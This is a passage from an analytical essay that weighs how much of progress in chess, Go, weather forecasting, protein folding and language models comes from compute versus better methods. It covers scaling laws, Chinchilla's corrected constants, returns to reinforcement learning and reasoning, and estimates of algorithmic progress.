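These fields could afford such growth because computation kept getting cheaper, largely because of Moore's law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Thompson and his colleagues warn that if computation stops getting cheaper, each further improvement of the same size will cost several times as much as the one before.

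### Two quantities that rise together

Thompson and his colleagues write that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in these fields. These figures are R² values, so they do not show that chess programs would have made only 12 percent of their progress without faster computers. If computers and programs had both improved at a perfectly steady rate for 50 years, a plot of ratings against compute would be a straight line with an R² of 100 percent, whatever each had contributed. This is a serious concern for chess, where AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since the first programs.

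The oil result shows how a regression can mislead. By the study's estimates, BP's success rate at a fixed level of compute fell by 14 percentage points a year, while each tenfold increase in compute added 43. BP's compute grew by about 70 percent a year, which would have added about 10 points a year. Together, these estimates imply that BP's success rate fell by about four points a year, or some 80 points over two decades, which is hard to believe. When two trends are this steady, a regression has little information with which to separate their effects.

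Thompson and his colleagues addressed this problem in an appendix by comparing changes instead of levels. They tested whether larger increases in compute from one system to the next went with larger increases in performance. The relationships became much weaker. In chess, a tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 93 Elo points, with a wide margin of error, and compute explained 3 percent of the variation. In Go, the figures were 209 points and 24 percent. In weather forecasting, the effect was statistically clear only for forecasts three days ahead. They point out that this is a harsh test, because programmers may need years to take full advantage of a new machine.

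The main argument that compute causes better performance rests on engineers' experiments. NOAA's staff can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one and see whether it improves. The Rosetta@home project, which predicts protein structures on volunteers' home computers, got better results when it tried more candidate structures for each protein. These experiments show that compute helps, but not how much of the historical improvement came from it, because the programs were improving over the same period.

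### Kasparov's level on a 1994 computer

Chess allows a better test, because old programs still run and new ones can be run slowly. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post, hippke (2020) limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading program of 2016, could examine. It still reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at a speed equivalent to 68 MIPS. An ordinary PC with a 486 processor ran at 70 MIPS in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. Moravec had rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, so better software had reduced the required computing power by a factor of more than 40,000. The true factor is probably smaller, because hippke simulated the old PC and gave the program more memory than that PC would have had.

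This counts against any claim that beating Kasparov required a supercomputer. Some compute may still be necessary, because every method needs a minimum amount, but that minimum depends on the method and can fall substantially.

On the other hand, nobody could have written Stockfish in 1994. Its developers test each proposed change by playing thousands of games between versions, on computers that volunteers lend them. Stockfish needs very little computing power to run, but developing it has taken a good deal of computing on later machines. Moravec had predicted something similar when he argued that faster machines help people find better methods.

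In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. To measure these effects separately, he offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would run old and new programs on both old and new hardware.

hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, responded by playing Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern machine. In 1,911 games Rebel managed 18 draws and no wins, which put it about 941 points behind.

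| Program | PC of 1994 | PC of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 13 | about 2,900 | 3,630 |

The figure of 2,900 is a rough estimate. hippke found that Stockfish 13, examining only 20,000 positions per move, plays about as well as Rebel does on a modern PC. The 1994 machine could examine about 90,000 positions per move, and a straight line between Stockfish's two known ratings gives about 2,900 at that speed.

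Replacing both the old program and the old computer adds 1,215 points. Rebel gained 274 of them from a computer about 200 times faster, so hippke credits compute with 23 percent. Replacing the program first would leave about 730 points, or 60 percent, to the faster computer, though the real share is probably somewhat lower because ratings rise more steeply at low speeds than a straight-line estimate implies. Neither answer is wrong, and they differ because Stockfish gains about 320 points from each tenfold increase in compute, while Rebel gains about 120. Much of the progress therefore required both the new program and the faster computer.

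Compute's share of the gain also depends on the period measured. For the roughly eight years between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, hippke credits compute with 30 to 50 percent of the gain.

None of these estimates comes near 88 percent. The line Thompson and his colleagues fitted predicts that a 200-fold increase in compute would add about 560 points, roughly twice what Rebel gained. The likely reason is that programs on faster computers were usually also newer and better written, so the regression's estimate of the effect of compute included the effect of better software.

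### Chess and Go programs that learn

Stockfish's later history is a problem for both sides. Drew Breunig presents it as a counterexample to Sutton in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025). In Breunig's account, Stockfish could search billions of positions but judged each one by rules that people had written. Its developers then borrowed an idea from Leela, a program that had learned chess by playing itself, and trained a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's to judge positions. The new Stockfish was stronger than Leela.

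Breunig is right that Stockfish is not a general method. Its search uses many techniques that work only for chess, and the small network was a clever way to save compute. But its developers replaced human knowledge of what makes a good position with a learned network, which is the kind of replacement Sutton's lesson predicts. The example is mainly evidence against the idea that the most general program, or the one with the most compute, must win.

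In Go, the computation moved from playing to training. A reader's comment on Christiano's post describes KataGo, a neural network program that reaches the rank of a strong amateur on a single processor core with almost no search. Older programs could not do this even on large clusters. KataGo needs so little compute during a game because its developers used a great deal to train it. Thompson and colleagues measured only the machine that plays, which may be one reason compute explains just 49 percent of the variation in Go.

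### Learned models of proteins and weather

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. In Rosetta@home's tests of an older approach, ten times as much computation improved results on the hardest proteins by about 3 percent. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won the field's main competition by a huge margin, with an average accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. At 3 percent per tenfold increase, the older approach would have needed many more orders of magnitude of compute to catch up.

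AlphaFold 2 is a mixed case. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures, which biologists had spent half a century determining by experiment. Its designers also built in knowledge of proteins, including the geometry of molecules and a way of comparing a protein with its evolutionary relatives. Training took a few weeks on 128 AI processor cores, a modest amount of computing by the standards of the time, so the success owed a lot to data and design. In 2024, though, its makers left much of the built-in geometry out of AlphaFold 3 and let the network learn more of it, as Sutton would have advised.

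The change in weather forecasting challenges the five-field study more directly. For decades, better forecasts came from simulating the physics of the atmosphere in finer detail on larger supercomputers. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of weather data. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, and beat the leading physics-based model on about 90 percent of the measures its developers tested. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that physics-based model, began using its own learned model alongside it in 2025.

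Anyone extending the study's line for weather would have expected such an improvement to require far more compute per forecast, but it required far less. The line described how one method responds to compute, so it no longer applied when the method changed. Sutton's claim fits this case better, because a general learning method overtook one built from human knowledge of physics. Yet GraphCast learned from a reconstruction of past weather that scientists produce by combining observations with a physics-based simulation, and it needs the same kind of reconstruction as the starting point for each forecast. Much of the physics that its designers left out of the network therefore entered through the data. Brooks had made a similar argument about labelled images.

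## What scaling laws say more compute buys

In chess and weather forecasting, computers and programs improved over the same decades, which makes their effects hard to separate. Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can keep the method the same, vary the amount of compute, and measure how well each model predicts text. Scaling laws are the formulas they fit to the results, and they are the best evidence for the claim that compute predicts performance.

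### How researchers measure a scaling law

Researchers train many models that share a design but differ in size and in how much text they learn from, then record each model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. To calculate the loss, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average these values over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

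A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity is 7. Roughly speaking, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, each tenfold increase in one quantity multiplies the other by the same factor. They also found that a network's width and depth made little difference within a wide range, as a believer in the compute theory would expect.

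Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula that separates the effects of size and data:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the model's loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Nobody can always guess how a sentence beginning "My favourite colour is" will end.
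- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having finite text. Researchers choose A, B, a and b to fit their measurements.

The last two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more scale can remove. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so total compute is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget C, a developer must train a larger model on less text.

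### How to divide a compute budget

Kaplan and his colleagues advised developers to use most of any increase in compute to make their models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers roughly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

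Hoffmann and his colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including the MMLU exam, where it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points higher.

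The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how Kaplan's team ran their experiments. Engineers normally shrink the adjustments to a model's parameters as training goes on, and the best schedule for this depends on the length of the run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all models, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. Most of their models were also very small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) add that the team left some parameters out of the count, and they treat the correction as a separate efficiency gain.

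Hoffmann's rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text than this because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

### What a hundred times more compute does

Hoffmann's published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

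L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

Ten times as many parameters divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. Ten times as much text divides the third by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The larger model would have

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81.

Increasing compute a hundredfold cuts the reducible loss from 0.247 to 0.124, or by about half. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
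|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.062 | 1.75 | 5.8 |

The same formula gives a reducible loss of 0.303 for Gopher and 0.247 for Chinchilla, though both were trained with about the same compute. So compute predicts loss well only if we also know how the developer divided it between model size and training text.

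Hoffmann's published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and found that the published formula did not fit them. The formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's other two methods implied about 20, which was also roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had made the fit worse.

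With the corrected constants, the same hundredfold increase cuts reducible loss by about 56 percent instead of 50. The curve therefore keeps roughly the same shape, but its estimated floor is higher. Besiroglu and his colleagues put the floor, E, at 1.82, slightly above the total loss of 1.814 that Hoffmann's constants predict for the 700-billion-parameter model. Nobody can measure the floor directly, so estimates of how much reducible loss remains are much less certain than measurements of the loss itself.

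*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's type of formula fits his own data well, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones grows. Still, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

### Whether there is enough text

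The 7-trillion-parameter model in the table would need 140 trillion tokens. *Will We Run Out of Data?*, a 2024 paper by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, estimated that people had published roughly 300 trillion tokens of text worth training on, with a wide margin of error. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 15-trillion-parameter model, which would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or some 46,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla. Developers who train small models on unusually large amounts of text would run out sooner.

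Developers can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text work nearly as well as fresh text, but further passes add less and less, and eventually nothing. Past that point the formula stops applying, because it assumes that every additional token is new. Adding compute would then keep shrinking only the term for model size. Model-written text may help where somebody can check its quality, as with mathematics and code.

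There is therefore enough text to scale beyond the level of the mid-2020s, but the supply limits how far the curve can be extended. Each tenfold increase in the table requires ten times as much text as well as more compute, and the best text is only part of the total.

### Reliable progress and poor returns

An optimist can read the table as a dependable guide to what more compute will achieve. Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss, so a company can plan an expensive training run with some confidence in the result. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

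The philosopher Toby Ord drew the opposite lesson in his 2025 essay *The Scaling Paradox*. He found it odd that AI had improved so quickly when the scaling laws that inspired the investment show such poor returns. Under Kaplan's 2020 formula, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Under Hoffmann's formula, total loss can't halve from Chinchilla's 1.94, because half of that is far below the floor. In the table, a hundred times as much compute reduces total loss by only 6 percent.

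Ord is right that the steady progress optimists expect depends on compute continuing to grow exponentially. If spending levelled off while methods and prices stayed the same, improvement would slow sharply. But this is a reason not to build larger models only if small reductions in loss bring small benefits, and a scaling law doesn't show whether they do. Chess programs also needed exponentially more computation for steady gains in rating, yet they overtook the best human players.

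Theories of why the power laws appear suggest one reason why small reductions in error might matter. Gundlach and colleagues note that most of these theories trace the laws to the structure of the data. In one version, examples vary along d independent dimensions, and a model handles each new case by comparing it with nearby examples. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes twice as many examples on a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions. Extra data therefore reduces the error very slowly when there are many dimensions.

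Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed another theory in 2023, in which a model learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often to predict text. If the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+a), then the error left after learning n skills follows a power law, proportional to about 1/nᵃ. The model learns grammar early, which removes a lot of error, and later skills such as spotting a flaw in a proof remove very little because few texts require them.

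Neither theory is the whole explanation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the standard design for language models, gains more from extra compute than an older type of network does, which could not happen if the data alone fixed the exponents.

### Lower loss and greater ability

A large gain in ability can produce only a tiny drop in loss. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether an argument is correct, and a better model raises the probability it assigns to the correct token in those cases from 10 to 90 percent. The average loss falls by ln 9 divided by 1,000, or about 0.002. The drop would be nearly invisible on a chart, even though the model has gone from usually wrong to usually right. A model could get the same reduction by learning to predict boilerplate slightly better.

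The difference became a policy question in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. The companies could agree not to pass a given level until they could better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They did not propose a level for the first limit.

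The OpenAI figures that Pachocki released are losses (log-perplexities), not perplexities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses are lower than Chinchilla's mainly because OpenAI measures them on its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is small for such a large change in ability, which supports the view that small reductions can be valuable, although part of that change came from later training that this measure leaves out. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

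Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised loss as a research tool but argued that it makes a poor limit because it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. He added that companies could evade the limit by making the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

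His evidence compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a group that included Albanie, developed the method behind the index. It combines about 40 tests by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, much as Elo ratings can compare chess players and chess puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures:

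| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives something like a lower bound on ability, but no upper bound.

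This is strong evidence against using loss as the only measure of ability. It doesn't show that pretraining has stopped mattering, since o1 and o3 needed a good pretrained model to start from. OpenAI's pretraining losses also began to fall much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, estimates that they fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards.

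OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so that acceleration is not a scaling law. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would show whether the newer models got more from each operation or simply used more operations. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and hardware at once. Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test text was limited and that, during the period, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens.

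### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is one of two newer ways to use compute. The developer gives a pretrained model problems whose answers a program can check, has it make many attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This partly avoids the data limit because the training text doesn't have to contain the solutions, but someone still has to supply problems and reliable ways to check the answers.

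The first gains from reinforcement learning were very large. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had raised a model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. By DeepSeek's figures, this took about 4 percent as much chip time as pretraining. Kaplan's table shows a gain of 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, and another 6.5 from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 had used about ten times as much compute as o1, both in reinforcement learning and in reasoning, so the second, smaller gain probably took far more compute than the first.

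Devvrit Khatri and colleagues measured the returns more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Success rates followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off towards a ceiling. Some changes in method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. The early part of a run predicted the later part fairly well, so reinforcement learning also has a scaling law, but a ceiling on a fixed set of problems is less encouraging than a power law.

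Ord argues that reinforcement learning is inherently inefficient. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Longer tasks make this worse. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used OpenAI's charts for o1 to estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in reasoning. He thinks the early gains took little compute because developers started from a very small amount. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, each further tenfold increase raises total training compute several times over.

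His estimate relies on one company's charts for one exam, and exam scores are a poor measure of returns once they approach 100 percent. A bit of information about whether a proof works may also be more useful than many bits about which word comes next. But the argument about the starting point is sound, and it implies that the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 should become harder to repeat.

So far, the broader record fits a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with entries into late 2026) points out that OpenAI's models account for that change, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If each company's rate of progress doubled once, when it adopted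 large-scale reinforcement learning, that would suggest a single change of method more than ever-increasing returns. The timing can't exclude other causes, such as AI coding tools.

### Returns to longer reasoning

The other newer way to use compute is to let a model work longer on each question. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or answer many times and pick the most common result. DeepSeek's model rose from 71.0 to 86.7 percent on the same competition when it used its most common answer from 64 attempts at each question. OpenAI's charts for o1 show accuracy rising by roughly the same amount each time compute per question is multiplied by a given factor. Ord reads them as showing an increase from about 20 to 80 percent for a hundred times the compute.

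These gains are large, but they require extra compute for every question. In the earlier example, a busy service giving 1,000-token replies took about a month to use as much compute as training had. If each reply took 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the service would use that much in about seven hours. Ord also thinks that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, so that better results bring permanently higher running costs.

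For some uses, cost matters less than Ord's criticism suggests. Most requests don't need long reasoning, and a company may spend thousands of dollars on a single valuable result. Developers can also train a cheaper model on an expensive model's successful answers, so they pay for those answers once instead of repeatedly. The criticism applies best to routine work, where a machine has to be cheaper than the person it replaces.

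How much a model gains from longer reasoning also depends on the model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggested in December 2026 that some models make better use of extra output tokens than others. They offer this as a possible reason why OpenAI's loss suddenly fell faster in 2026 while broad indexes of ability showed no such break. If this hypothesis is right, a forecast based on pretraining loss needs a second curve for each model, showing how its results improve as it uses more compute on a question.

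## How much of AI progress compute explains

A scaling law describes how performance improves with more compute when the method stays the same. Developers keep changing their methods, so a scaling law alone can't show how much of the past decade's progress came from compute.

The question also has at least three meanings. It can mean how much of the difference between models comes from differences in their compute, how much of the improvement in the best models came from growth in compute, or how good the best models would be now if compute had never grown. These can have different answers. Suppose ten companies each train a model this year with the same compute, a hundred times what anyone used last year. Compute explains none of the differences among the ten models, because they all used the same amount, but it may explain most of their lead over last year's models. Suppose also that all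 ten use a new design that works only in very large models. The design counts as a better method, but it would have helped nobody without the extra compute.

### What separates 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. (Thompson also led the study of chess, Go and three other fields.) They calculated each model's training compute from its size and the length of its training text, and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They corrected the scores so that pure guessing would earn zero, then fitted this equation:

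log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so a score of 50 percent has log-odds of zero. The period effect measures improvements that developers share at a given level of compute. The company effect measures one developer's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to a single model.

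Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.2. That raises a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent, but a score of 90 percent only to 95, because few questions remain to get right. Shared improvements added 0.69 to the log-odds between the first and last of the study's three periods, the same gain as from 7.5 times as much compute.

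Compute explained only 32 percent of the variation among the 809 models. Company effects explained up to 18 percent and shared improvements about 3 percent, leaving a remainder of 47 percent.

The choice of models accounts for some of that remainder. Most of them come from a public leaderboard where anyone could post a modified version of an existing model, and 770 entries on it derive from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues generally gave a modified version the same amount of training text as its base model. Two versions of one model therefore have the same recorded compute, and any difference between their scores is attributed to something other than compute. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45 percent.

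To reach the same score, a typical small developer needed about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft and 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. Even within the major companies, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th. Some of this difference is due to skill, but the compute figures leave out a lot. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from text written by larger models, whose compute isn't counted. Errors in estimating a model's compute also make it look more or less efficient than it is.

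### The advance at the frontier

The best model of the study's first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 percent. The best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent and used about 5,000 times as much compute, or 3.7 orders of magnitude more. At 0.79 points of log-odds per order of magnitude, the predicted gain is 2.9 points. The actual gain was 2.5 points, so the extra compute more than accounts for it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* likewise describes GPT-4.5 as widely seen as disappointing.

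In their summary, Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. When they divide each model's score among the parts of the equation, compute accounts for 77 percent of Llama 2's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. These percentages depend partly on which period comes first, because the equation sets shared improvements to zero in that period. A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Compute grew by 3.7 orders of magnitude while shared methods contributed 0.9, so compute supplied 81 percent of the combined total.

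Compute explains a larger share of progress at the frontier because the leaders increased their compute 5,000-fold while shared methods improved 7.5-fold. The equation uses one coefficient for every model, so compute has the same effect at the frontier as elsewhere. Below the frontier, many models have similar compute and differ for other reasons.

The single coefficient is also the weakest part of the calculation. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the larger models from major developers, the coefficient fell from 0.79 to 0.47. The table applies both sets of estimates to the same advance.

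| Contribution to the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, in log-odds | Estimates from all 809 models | Estimates from 61 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared improvements | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

With the larger models' coefficients, compute accounts for about two thirds of the gain, and the contribution of shared methods rises from 7.5-fold to about 50-fold. Sixty-one models are too few to show with any confidence that this estimate is better, but it suggests that "80 to 90 percent" is too precise.

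Companies also keep the compute of their largest models secret, so the study uses an outside website's estimates for 16 of them, including GPT-4.5. Without those 16, the comparison ends at DeepSeek V3, and compute contributes 1.5 points. That would be about four fifths of the 1.8-point total gain implied by the scores. However, the study's table gives the total as 2.5 points and lists contributions that add up to only 1.2, so this check is hard to rely on. When the analysis was repeated with a mathematics test, compute accounted for about three quarters of performance at the frontier.

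The data stop in March 2025. They exclude ten reasoning models because the researchers did not know how much compute those models used on each question. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Counting only pretraining compute would attribute all of those gains to better methods. Some came from more compute, but the first big gains from reinforcement learning took little compute, so a full count would probably still give methods a larger share than they get in the study. Mertens and colleagues found that when they included the ten reasoning models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

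### Effective compute and the 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) covered a longer period in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts, such as Wikipedia articles. They started from Hoffmann's scaling-law formula and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token of training text worth more, by a constant percentage every year. On this assumption, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a wide margin of error (2 to 22 months in the published version).

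They express the result as effective compute. If a company uses ten times as much compute, and better methods make each operation worth four of the old ones, its effective compute has grown 40-fold. They estimate by extrapolation that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew a millionfold. Effective compute therefore grew about 22 billion-fold, or 10.3 orders of magnitude. Physical compute accounted for 6 of those orders of magnitude, or 58 percent.

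Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement using Shapley values, which average the credit over every possible order of upgrades. In the earlier chess example, compute gets 23 percent of the credit if one upgrades the computer first and about 60 percent if one upgrades the program first, so its Shapley value would be about 41 percent. For language models, larger models and longer training texts got 60 to 95 percent of the credit, and better methods got the rest.

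The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a trend, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain even half that size. The figure may also be badly biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If a company with excellent methods can lead the field with a modest amount of data, the models trained on the most data will tend to be those built with weaker methods. A regression will then underestimate how useful data is and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

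There is some sign of this bias. In controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed, the part of the loss due to limited data falls as the amount of data raised to the power −0.37. The fit by Ho and colleagues implies a power of only about −0.04. If selection bias explains all of the difference, they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and methods would take about six years to halve the compute needed instead of eight months. Whitfill presents this as a first pass. The bias could also run the other way, if the companies with the most data also have the best methods. Mertens and colleagues partly avoid the problem because their company effects account for steady differences between developers, but a company can still decide to spend more on a model that looks promising.

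Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts much of the criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold a year, because different approaches support this. For instance, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on the MMLU exam. His best guess is tenfold a year, including gains after pretraining and from better data, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

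### Gains that appear only at large scale

If methods really became thousands of times more efficient, it should be possible to find the inventions responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to do this in a November 2025 study. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer way of marking word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (a small calculation inside each layer) reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Improvements also overlapped. Separate tests suggested that four improvements together would reduce compute by a factor of 3.4, but the actual reduction was a factor of 1.33.

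Together, the changes tested at this scale reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates of the savings from data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token, brought the total to a factor of about 76. The figure of 22,000 is nearly 300 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory, by training both at a range of sizes. Reducible loss fell as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for a modern transformer. A transformer therefore needs only 10^(0.067/0.093), or about 5.3, times as much compute to get the improvement an LSTM gets from ten times as much. This means the transformer's compute advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase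 in the LSTM's compute.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper takes as the 2023 frontier, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by an estimated factor of 352. Hoffmann's better balance between model size and training text reduces it by another factor of 3.7, a gain that also grows with compute at large scales. Everything else tested adds a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, within a factor of seven of the estimate by Ho and colleagues. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930.) On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the total gain comes from the first two changes, which matter more as compute grows.

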